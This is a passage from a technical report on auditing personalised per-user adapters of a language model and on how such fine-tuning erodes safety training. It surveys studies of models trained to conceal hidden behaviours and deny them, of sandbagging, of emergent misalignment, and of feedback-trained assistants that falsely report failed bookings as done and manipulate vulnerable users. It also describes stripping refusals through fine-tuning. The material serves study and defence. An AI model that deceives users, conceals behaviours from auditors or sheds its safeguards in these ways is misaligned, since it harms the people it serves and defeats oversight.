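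| Trusted hardware | Anyone who receives the chip's report | A particular program ran on a genuine chip | That the program was well designed, or that no copies exist elsewhere |
| Cryptographic proof | Anyone who receives the proof | The computation met the conditions in the proof | Anything outside those conditions, such as leftover backups |
| Third-party inspection | Auditor with the provider's agreement, or regulator | The state of the files and procedures examined | What the inspector didn't see, or what happens after the visit |

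## Finding out what a personal copy has learned

A user may want to know what their copy has learned even if they don't want anything deleted. Some of it will be facts from their messages, such as a colleague's name. The copy may also have learned inferences that nobody wrote down, and its dispositions may have changed, for example if it now habitually agrees with the user. An auditor can find most of the facts in the training data, but has to examine the model to find the rest of what the copy has learned.

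### The update log

The training log described earlier as evidence of deletion is also the record that takes the fewest resources to keep for this kind of audit. Each line should identify a passage, the conversation it came from, the night it was used for training, and the checkpoints before and after. At 100 bytes a line and 300 passages and paraphrases a night, a year's log takes up 11 MB, about as much as the conversations themselves, and writing it takes almost no computing.

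If the copy starts calling the user's sister by the wrong name, the auditor can search the source data for that name and use the log to see which night's training included it. With 30 checkpoints, the auditor can also test the middle one, then the middle of the half where the change first appeared, and find the night in about five steps, provided that the change appeared at once and lasted. This search cannot date a change more than 30 nights old, because every checkpoint already contains it.

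The log can also help separate stated facts from inferences. If the copy answers as though the user has a diagnosis but no logged passage mentions one, the copy was not trained on an explicit statement of it.

But a log lists only what went into training, and a model can generalise in ways that the text doesn't suggest. Models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, for example, have also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. In the experiments on subliminal learning described earlier, a log would have listed only sequences of numbers, with no mention of the preference for owls that the model picked up from them. If the user refused to have their conversations stored, the identifiers in the log point to text that no longer exists.

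### Comparing answers with the base model's

The simplest test of the model itself is to put the same questions to the personal copy and the base model, with any memory feature switched off. The auditor should ask each question several times, because the answers vary. A consistent difference comes from the adapter.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much an investigator can find out by questioning a model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests, and then to deny having it. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs.

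More elaborate prompting raised this to 58 percent. In the most successful tool, another model wrote many openings of plain text, without the usual chat format, and the altered model continued them. This can bring out material that the altered model wouldn't produce as an assistant. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents that described the behaviour. The gain was modest for models trained on conversations that displayed the behaviour, and such conversations are closer to the data a personal copy learns from.

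A personal copy could easily become deferential, and long conversations revealed deference more often. When the investigator could read transcripts from a tool that automatically holds such conversations, it identified deference in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But its success rate across all behaviours fell to 30.9 percent.

The investigator succeeded if any one of its ten guesses was right, but the auditor of a real copy wouldn't know which of the ten to believe. On the other hand, the altered models had been trained to conceal what they did, and a provider has no reason to train a personal copy that way.

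### Reading differences in internal activity

Researchers call a model's intermediate results its activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts the activations even when the model is reading about something else. They ran 10,000 random web passages through a model before and after fine-tuning, and took the average difference at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens:

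*d*(*j*) = average of [*h*_tuned(*j*) − *h*_base(*j*)],

where *h*(*j*) is the activation at token *j*.

They interpreted *d* in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name the words closest to *d*, and they added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. One of their models had learned to express a love of cats from sequences of numbers. When they added *d* and asked this model for a joke about a barista, its reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

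The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. GPT-5 received these readings and could put five questions to both the base and the fine-tuned model. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91 percent of the models and described it in fair detail for 30 percent. With 50 questions and no readings, those figures fell to 39 percent and 1 percent. Since every model had been fine-tuned, the results don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

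A personal copy would be harder to examine this way. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. In their account, a model trained on texts that all share a subject can predict them better by representing that subject all the time. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no investigating agent's average score was higher than the grade for naming the main topic. Broad training on chats left few or no traces. A user's conversations about work, meals and holidays are similarly mixed. The method might reveal that an adapter belongs to a tax lawyer, but it is unlikely to reveal a few remarks about an illness.

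Diff Mining, a newer method from May 2026, tries to separate several training aims by sorting the words it extracts into clusters. MATS, a research training programme, reports that the method found more than a third of the biases planted in a set of models without using questions aimed at those biases.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning changed. They began by making 4,760 small adapters for the same base model. Each one made the model bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, but only after a message containing a secret code. They then trained a single reporting adapter to run alongside 4,660 of these and answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" The training minimised

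average over *i* of −log *p*(correct answer for adapter *i* | base model + adapter *i* + reporting adapter).

They tested the reporting adapter on the remaining 100. With Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5, even though the question didn't include the secret code. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21.

The ability to describe one kind of change didn't carry over to others. Goel and colleagues also made adapters that had learned about a news event. The reporting adapter trained on topics scored only 1.25 at describing what they had learned, while one trained on news events scored 4.22. A version trained to report the secret codes that trigger a behaviour got none of 100 right on any of five models. An audit of this kind can therefore find a behaviour without finding its trigger.

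Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to larger models and hundreds of training examples with more varied behaviours. They also added a training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. On AuditBench, an investigator with this tool succeeded in 59 percent of runs. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53 percent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 58 percent for plain text continuation, so the advantage may be small.

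The reporting adapter's main weakness is false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to the unchanged base model, many of the behaviours it described came from the adapter's own training examples. They also tested it on two models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform. It reported something like sandbagging in 33.0 percent of those models' answers, but also in 15.8 percent of answers from models that don't sandbag.

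Another test used a model with 52 related habits, which is closer to a personal copy that has learned many things at once. Across 100 questions, the reports covered 16 of the habits but not the aim that connected them, which was to score well with an automatic grader.

The method suits a service whose users all share one base model, because the provider can train a single reporting adapter and use it on every user's copy. Larger models gave better reports. On behaviours similar to the training examples, accuracy rose from 37.7 percent for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 percent for one with 14 billion.

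Researchers planted the behaviour on purpose in these experiments, but in a personal copy the changes that matter may be side effects. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured how 213 fine-tuned models from the public collection Hugging Face differed from their base models in compliance with harmful requests, across 13 categories. They then trained reporting adapters to describe these shifts. The adapters also worked on models and categories they hadn't been trained on. Adapters that process the base model's activations and the change from fine-tuning separately generally did better than the earlier design, which adds them together. A provider could train reporting adapters on other side effects in the same way, but it would first have to measure each one in a large set of copies.

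### Measuring traits with persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract one from nothing more than a description of the trait in words. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, the software collects activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

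*v* = average *h* (sycophantic answers) − average *h* (other answers).

To audit a copy, the provider gives it and the base model the same questions and calculates how far the average activation has moved along this direction:

shift = (*h*_copy − *h*_base) · *v* / ‖*v*‖.

A positive shift means movement towards sycophancy. The provider can apply the same calculation to training text before using it. If a passage's activations lie unusually far along *v*, training on that passage is likely to push the copy in the same direction, and the provider can hold the passage back for review. This gives an estimate of each passage's effect on the model, which the update log lacks.

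The provider still has to decide how large a shift counts as a finding. A low threshold would flag copies that have merely adopted a warm tone because their users like it, while a high one would miss real sycophancy. To set the threshold, the provider needs some copies whose behaviour people have already judged. A persona vector also measures only the trait that someone thought to describe, so it is better for monitoring known problems than for discovering new ones.

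### Translating internal activity into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activations into sentences and doesn't need examples with known answers. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes an explanation of it. A second copy receives only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training adjusts both to minimise

average of ‖*h* − *h*_reconstructed‖².

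An explanation scores well if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation, but the formula doesn't require it to be true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

The researchers also found that the explanations reveal what a model assumes about a user, such as gender or occupation, when the conversation only implies it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model assumed the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. An auditor of a personal copy would likewise be looking for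 assumptions about the user that the user never stated.

In Anthropic's main test, an auditing agent had to find the hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits in an altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the tool and in less than 3 percent without it. The tool's explanations contain false details, such as a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these errors usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens.

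Another limit is the amount of text the tool generates, which is hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 each, explaining every token of an 8,000-token conversation would take 2.4 million tokens, as many as the example user's year of text. An auditor would have to choose a few points in a few conversations.

Anthropic's interpretability team is nevertheless moving towards such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced a shift from fully explaining how models work to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team is finding it tractable to translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on this work, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The auditor of a personal copy should likewise treat an explanation as a lead to be checked by other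 means.

### Finding an inferred illness

The user in the section on consent wrote about bad sleep, a drug and missed deadlines, but never about depression. Suppose their personal copy now treats them as depressed. When it drafts emails to their manager, for example, it keeps adding requests for a lighter workload.

A search of the source data for "depression" finds nothing. The auditor should search the synthetic training data as well, because the model that writes the summaries may have stated the inference. If it did, the auditor can check the log to see which nights' training used that summary.

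If it didn't, the best next step is to compare the copy's answers with the base model's. With memory off, the auditor gives both models the same neutral requests, such as "Plan my Saturday". Someone who doesn't know which model wrote each answer then marks any that assume the user's mood is low. If the auditor can see probabilities, they can also compare how each model completes "The main problem with my health is". Suppose the probability of "depression" is 1 percent in the base model and 9 percent in the copy, while the probabilities of "asthma" and "diabetes" hardly change. The difference between the change for "depression" and the changes for the other illnesses matters more than the 9 percent, because training on personal messages might raise the probability of every illness.

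The other methods are less suitable starting points. Traces of a few weeks of remarks about sleep would probably disappear in an average over random web text. A reporting adapter might output the correct inference if the provider had trained it on similar cases, but it might also output a false one. A natural language autoencoder could produce an explanation that includes the user's low mood while the copy plans that Saturday, and the auditor could check whether the base model's activations produce the same explanation. An auditor who already suspects depression could build a persona vector for "treats the user as depressed" and measure how far the copy has shifted along it.

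Retraining is the strongest way to confirm which messages caused an inference. For about $1 per adapter, the provider trains several with the messages about sleep, the drug and the deadlines, and several without them. If only the first group produces replies that treat the user's mood as low, those messages caused the inference, but the test doesn't show whether the user is depressed.

### What the user can demand

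Article 15 of the GDPR gives the user a right of access, which means the provider must confirm that it is processing their data, explain why and for how long, and supply a copy. Chambers' *The right of data subjects to obtain a copy* describes a case in which a man asked CRIF, a company that reports on people's creditworthiness, for the data it held on him. In its 2023 judgment, the Court of Justice held that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly. An adapter sent as a 27 MB file of numbers is faithful but not intelligible, so the provider should include the conversations, the synthetic texts, the log and the results of any audit it has already done. The GDPR doesn't specify whether the provider must also test the personal copy for inferences that the provider hasn't written down.

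Under Article 16, the user can have inaccurate data corrected. If a stored summary wrongly describes the user as depressed, the provider can rewrite it, but an adapter contains no text to edit. Training the adapter on "I am not depressed" might change its answers, but would also add a sentence about depression to training data that had none. Retraining it without the messages that led to the inference avoids this. If the user really is depressed, there is no error to correct, and they would have to withdraw consent or ask for erasure instead.

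The right to an explanation is narrower, applying only when a company makes a decision about someone solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that the explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it.

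The company doesn't have to disclose its algorithm. According to heise online's *ECJ*, it may be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can't refuse simply by citing trade secrets. It has to submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

Drafting an email isn't a decision of this kind, but rejecting a job application could be. The right can apply even if another company makes the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If an insurer relied as heavily on a personal copy's assessment of its user, the provider might owe the user an explanation. Retraining the copy without certain messages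 would help to provide one by showing whether the assessment would have been different without them.

### Who should carry out the audit

An audit for inferences can create a record that the user would not want to exist. An assumption that was spread over 13.6 million numbers in the copy becomes a sentence in a file, "This user may be depressed", which an employee could read, a thief could steal and a court could order the provider to disclose. The sentence is health data whether or not it is true, so the provider needs explicit consent to produce it. Consent to training doesn't obviously cover this, so the provider should ask for it separately on the consent screen.

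Scanning every copy would be worse, because most of the findings could be wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the million users have depression, their copies reflect it, and a reporting adapter is as accurate as the one in the sandbagging test. It would correctly flag 16,500 users with depression and mistakenly flag 150,100 without it, so about nine in ten reports would be false. The adapter could be more or less accurate at detecting health conditions than sandbagging, so the provider would have to measure its accuracy before scanning anyone.

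The methods differ in how much they expose about the user. A shift along the sycophancy vector is a single number and reveals little. Checking the model's safeguards with a fixed set of questions doesn't require anyone to read the user's messages. Open-ended questioning and text explanations can bring up anything, including what the user has written about Anna.

For the example service, a reasonable division of access would be:

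| Who | What they could examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| User | Both models' answers, the log, the training texts and any test on request | The provider confirms their identity first, since anyone holding an unlocked phone could ask the same questions |
| Provider's software | Every copy, with fixed questions and a published list of traits | It stores scores only, and the list excludes health and other sensitive subjects |
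| Provider's staff | One user's copy and conversations, to investigate a fault | The user agrees each time, access expires, and the user can see who looked |
| Outside auditor | Copies trained on invented people, and volunteers' copies | The auditor doesn't keep transcripts or adapters |
| Data protection authority | Whatever its investigation requires | The law requires its demands to be necessary and proportionate |
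| Employer that pays for the accounts | Totals for the whole workforce | No individual results, and no totals for groups small enough to identify someone |

The provider can write a year of messages for each of 100 fictional users, some of whom sleep badly over the winter, train an adapter on each user's messages, and test the copies as intrusively as it likes. The training would cost about $100. The tests would show how often the service infers depression from such messages and how often that inference is wrong, but not what any real user's copy has inferred. To find that out, the provider can give users the same tests to run themselves and delete the results from its own systems after displaying them.

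## How personal training weakens safeguards, and how to limit it

An audit may find that a personal copy complies with requests the base model refuses, even though its user never wanted that. Companies teach a model to refuse by adjusting its weights, just as they teach it everything else, and no separate part holds the safeguards. An adapter doesn't overwrite the base weights, W, but the personal copy computes with W + BA, where BA is the adapter's contribution, so BA can cancel what safety training added to W.

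### Why refusals are fragile

Safety training may change little more than how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave harmful requests to a version of Llama-2-7B that had no safety training, and 68.6 percent of its answers were harmful. When they made every answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot", this fell to 2.1 percent. The model had learned from ordinary writing that compliance rarely follows such an apology. Safety training can therefore succeed by making these openings likely, without changing how the model writes the rest of the answer.

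Safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of the model's answers to harmful requests. The safety-trained version began 96.1 percent of these answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In a token-by-token comparison on harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

Further training changes the first few tokens of an answer most, because it pushes harder to raise a token's probability when the model considers that token unlikely. In a test with harmful examples, the opening tokens had the highest loss and their probabilities changed most. Qi, Panda and colleagues think the same weakness probably explains the damage from harmless data. A user's chat history consists almost entirely of answers that start by helping, so training on it could make helpful openings more likely for every request.

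Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for the damage in the weights. For each harmful request, they calculated *g*, the direction in which changing the weights would most increase log *p*(refusal), and averaged *gg*ᵀ over many requests. The largest eigenvalue of this average measures how strongly a small weight change in the most sensitive direction affects refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in one weight matrix of the last layer, while the same measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. They conclude that the model still detects harmful requests, but that detecting them no longer leads to refusal.

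One of their tests supports this well: starting each answer with an apology cut harmful answers from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in one damaged model, though only from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in another. A second test, which copied the last layer's output from the undamaged model into the damaged one, is less convincing. It restored 96.9 percent of the preference for refusing, but a model does almost nothing after its last layer except turn that layer's output into token probabilities, so the swap would restore the first word whatever had caused the damage.

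*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations that are still under consideration, including a tendency for models to return towards their behaviour before safety training, and harm from new data that resemble the safety data.

### Harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first drew wide attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. They sent the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the highest score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect. Larger training steps and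 smaller batches generally increased the damage. Fraud and malware were among the categories where safeguards weakened most.

Guo, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. They compared training all the weights with training a rank-32 adapter. The table shows the results for Alpaca, averaged over two runs. General knowledge is measured by a four-option test, where guessing gives 25 percent.

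| Model and method | Harmful answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | General knowledge, before and after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6%, 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6%, 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3%, 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5, adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3%, 71.7% |

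The adapter results are more worrying for a personal service than the results of training all the weights, because the damage is harder to notice. After training on 5,000 examples, the Llama model with an adapter had lost only about three points of general knowledge, but it answered nearly half of the harmful requests. Training all the weights produced dramatic figures, but the set-up was aggressive. A Llama model that scores 28 percent on general knowledge has lost nearly all of that knowledge, and no company would release it.

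Extra safety training before adaptation didn't reliably help. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained one version of Llama on 256 additional safety examples, which reduced its harmful answers to zero. After adapter training on 100 harmless examples, 24.5 percent of its answers were harmful, compared with 2.4 percent for the version without the extra safety training. A perfect safety score before release is therefore a poor guide to how well the safeguards will last.

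The example service trains on about 300 passages and paraphrases a night, so it passes 5,000 in 17 nights. The adapters in the study went through their examples five times, and the service would match that amount of training in about 12 weeks. The service's adapters have half the rank of the study's and are only in the attention part of the model, while the sensitive matrix that Guo, Chen and colleagues found is outside it.

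But that placement doesn't seem to offer much protection. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used rank-16 adapters on the same four attention matrices as the example service. It trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal tasks, then programming, with three passes through 5,000 examples of each. A safety score that averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from social bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6, and for Mistral-7B from 88.7 to 39.2.

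The absolute scores need an independent check. A starting score of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74 out of 100, since the other two parts can't exceed 100. That is surprisingly high for a small model from 2023. The final scores also don't separate the effect of training three times from the effect of using three times as much data.

The number of training rounds probably does matter. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a model on seven tasks in a row and measured how far its internal results moved. With adapters, the movement kept growing through all seven tasks. With a separate memory table that left the rest of the model fixed, it reached 25 percent after the first task and stayed there. Wu measured the loss of skills rather than of refusals. But if safeguards also weaken gradually inside the model, its behavior may still change suddenly.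 *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier work which found that safety holds within a region of possible weights and collapses abruptly at its edge. A user's copy could therefore pass its safety tests for months and then fail after one more routine night of training.

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, about the size of the example's base model. Guo, Chen and colleagues leave open whether the largest models are as fragile. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) also reports the problem in models that process sound.

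### Narrow data with broad effects

Fine-tuning on data that is bad in one narrow way can also spoil a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, and later published the work in *Nature*. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the rate was about 20 percent for GPT-4o, about 50 percent for the more recent GPT-4.1 and 4.7 percent for an open Qwen model.

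Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with wrong advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

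They propose that a model learns from its general training to imitate many sorts of characters, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens such a character because this makes the advice easier to predict, and the character's other habits are strengthened too. They found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Shifting the original model's activations along this direction produced misaligned answers, and shifting the misaligned models' activations the opposite way suppressed them.

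The effect is also strong in larger open models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 model on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

Very little trainable capacity is enough to cause emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model with a single rank-1 adapter. On a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers, while the example service trains 13.6 million per user. But they also found the effect brittle. How easily a model became misaligned, and how easily it recovered, depended on superficial features of the data such as answer length.

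Models with emergent misalignment gave harmful answers to innocent questions but handled harmful requests much as before, so a provider that tests only refusals would miss a copy with this problem. Training on harmless data tends to have the opposite effect, making a model more likely to comply with harmful requests while leaving its answers to innocent questions mostly unchanged.

Adapters aren't always safer than training all the weights. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code using each method. With low-rank adapters, 3.4 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent when they trained all the weights. They suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn the specific habit of writing insecure code, so it learns the simpler behavior of being generally malicious. When they trained all the weights on openly bad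 medical advice, though, more than a fifth of answers were misaligned. The study covers one family of models, and some results come from a single run.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers in the training data were wrong, but for code it took 75 percent. Few users' data would reach either level over a year of mixed conversation, but a user who spends a fortnight giving an assistant plausible but false medical articles might reach the 25 percent level during that period.

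The form of the training data also affects the risk. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those most closely linked to the harmful persona, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers made from the same content did. The example service turns its users' documents into questions and answers every night, so it should at least check the synthetic text separately, since a harmless document can become a riskier training example.

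### Deliberate misuse

Some users will want a copy of the model without safeguards. In a 2023 study, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 by training them on a small amount of harmful data, and OpenAI's checks on uploaded data didn't stop them. Examples that contained nothing openly harmful worked similarly well, and none of the screening tools they tried flagged those examples. They told OpenAI before publishing, so its checks may have changed since.

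In the example service, the damage would stay in that user's adapter, but that user's copy of the model could still help them harm other people. Someone other than the user could also cause the damage. A service that trains on shared folders and incoming documents learns from whoever wrote them, and Wang and colleagues warn that someone could poison a model with wrong data that look innocuous.

### When the user's approval drives the training

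The studies so far used fixed sets of examples. The example service also trains on ratings and corrections, which reward the copy for pleasing one person. No published experiment appears to have tracked the safeguards of adapters trained nightly on a real person's conversations and approval. Papers on personal adapters mostly measure how well the answers suit the user. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) acknowledges that good results on its measures don't establish safety in high-stakes domains, and warns that personalisation may amplify a wrong guess about what the user wants.

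The closest evidence comes from simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another model that played the user. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of conversation, rating and training. A booking assistant learned to claim that a booking had gone through when its software had failed. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence when the user seemed to want that.

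The researchers then made only 2 percent of the simulated users susceptible to this kind of encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration.

If each user has a separate adapter, the model doesn't need to recognise which users are vulnerable. In a shared model, the ratings of sensible users counter those of vulnerable ones, but a vulnerable user's adapter learns from that user alone. However, an adapter may learn less from one person's ratings than the model did in the simulation, which drew on more than 12,000 opening conversations for each type of task. Someone who rates ten answers a day gives 3,650 ratings a year. Real people also disapprove of flattery more often than a model instructed to like it.

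Many users would prefer a warm assistant and would reward it for warmth, but training for warmth might be enough to make a model less reliable and less safe. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports substantially more errors after such training, whereas training on the same data rewritten in a cold style changed error rates by between −3 and +13 percentage points. Asking for warmth in the prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect than training for it. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model trained for warmth complied with harmful requests in an affectionate tone. When the training data was written in a less agreeable character, the resulting model refused and still sounded warm.

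Sycophancy can also spread between subjects. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained models to be sycophantic about medical advice and found a roughly regular relationship between their resulting sycophancy in that field and in four others. If a copy learns to agree with its user about their diet, the provider shouldn't assume that its advice on their investments is unaffected.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It tested open models at successive stages of training and found that sycophancy was largely in place before they were trained on human preferences, and that this training often changed it little. Those preferences came from general datasets, which are much less one-sided than a single user's ratings. Still, the study suggests monitoring what the copy imitates as closely as what its user rewards. If the nightly training includes the assistant's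 own replies, a flattering reply becomes an example to imitate even when the user ignores it.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine leading models by putting information about the user in the prompt, without changing the models' weights. With this information, the models generally offered more emotional validation. They challenged the user's assumptions more when acting as advisers, but gave up their own position more easily when acting as social companions. Personalisation's effect on how readily a model defers therefore depends on its role, so a copy that its user treats as a friend deserves more scrutiny than one that drafts contracts.

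### Screening the data and adding safety examples

Screening removes harmful passages before training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried three existing moderation tools on 100 plainly harmful requests, and the tools flagged 17, 4 and 6 of them. GPT-4 flagged all 100, so a capable model can do the screening. But screening can't remove the risk from harmless data. Guo, Chen and colleagues selected the harmless examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with safety. One selection method reduced harmful answers after training from 83.0 to 54.2 percent for one version of Llama, but with another method a different version did worse than with random examples.

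Examining the model's internal activity may catch more. The persona vectors described in the previous section can be used to score a passage before the copy learns from it. Wang and colleagues saw activity along the toxic persona direction rise when only 5 percent of the training data were bad, well below the share at which their behavioural tests showed anything wrong.

Screening reduces privacy somewhat, and it can backfire when the model is trained on ratings. Williams and colleagues used a model to remove problematic conversations. This worked in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filter missed.

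Mixing safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) into the training data costs little and helps somewhat. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. With 500 safety examples added, the rate after training was 19.7 percent, and using 1,000 did not lower it further. If safety examples made up a tenth of the example service's nightly training data, they would add about 10 cents to the yearly training cost of about $1 per user.

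Training on approval is again the harder case. Williams and colleagues found that adding safety data barely reduced the manipulation but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a provider could easily conclude, wrongly, that the safety data had worked.

### Restricting what an update can change

Another approach limits the direction in which training may move the weights. Safe LoRA, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes it, starts from the difference between a model's weights with and without safety training:

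*V* = *W*_aligned − *W*_unaligned.

After fine-tuning, the software projects the adapter's update *BA* onto the directions in *V*. If the projected update differs too much from the original, the software treats the original as a threat to safety and replaces it with the projected version. This takes little computation, but the provider needs both versions of the base model.

SafeAnchor works during training and nearly the other way round. It identifies the directions *U* in which the adapter's weights most affect refusals, and removes that part from each training step *g*:

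*g*_new = *g* − *UU*ᵀ*g*.

The method relaxes this rule where safety matters less, penalises changes in the copy's answers to safety questions, and tests its refusals after every round of training. If refusals have weakened by more than 5 percent, the method briefly trains the copy on safety examples.

The SafeAnchor experiment compared several defences over the same three rounds of training on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last column shows how much of the improvement on medical, legal and programming tasks each defence kept.

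| Method | Safety score | Task score | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.4 | 38.2 | – |
| Ordinary adapter | 43.6 | 62.7 | 100% |
| Vaccine, which prepares the base model in advance | 58.9 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 | 80% |
| 10 percent safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 | 93% |
| SafeGrad, which removes training steps' conflict with safety | 67.4 | 59.2 | 86% |
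| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 95% |

Vaccine, Safe LoRA and SafeGrad were all designed for a single round of fine-tuning, and none came close to preserving the original score over three rounds. Simply adding safety examples did better than two of them. These results come from the inventors of a competing method, who had an incentive to tune their own more carefully. A fair comparison also needs task scores, because a defence can look safe merely by stopping the copy from learning.

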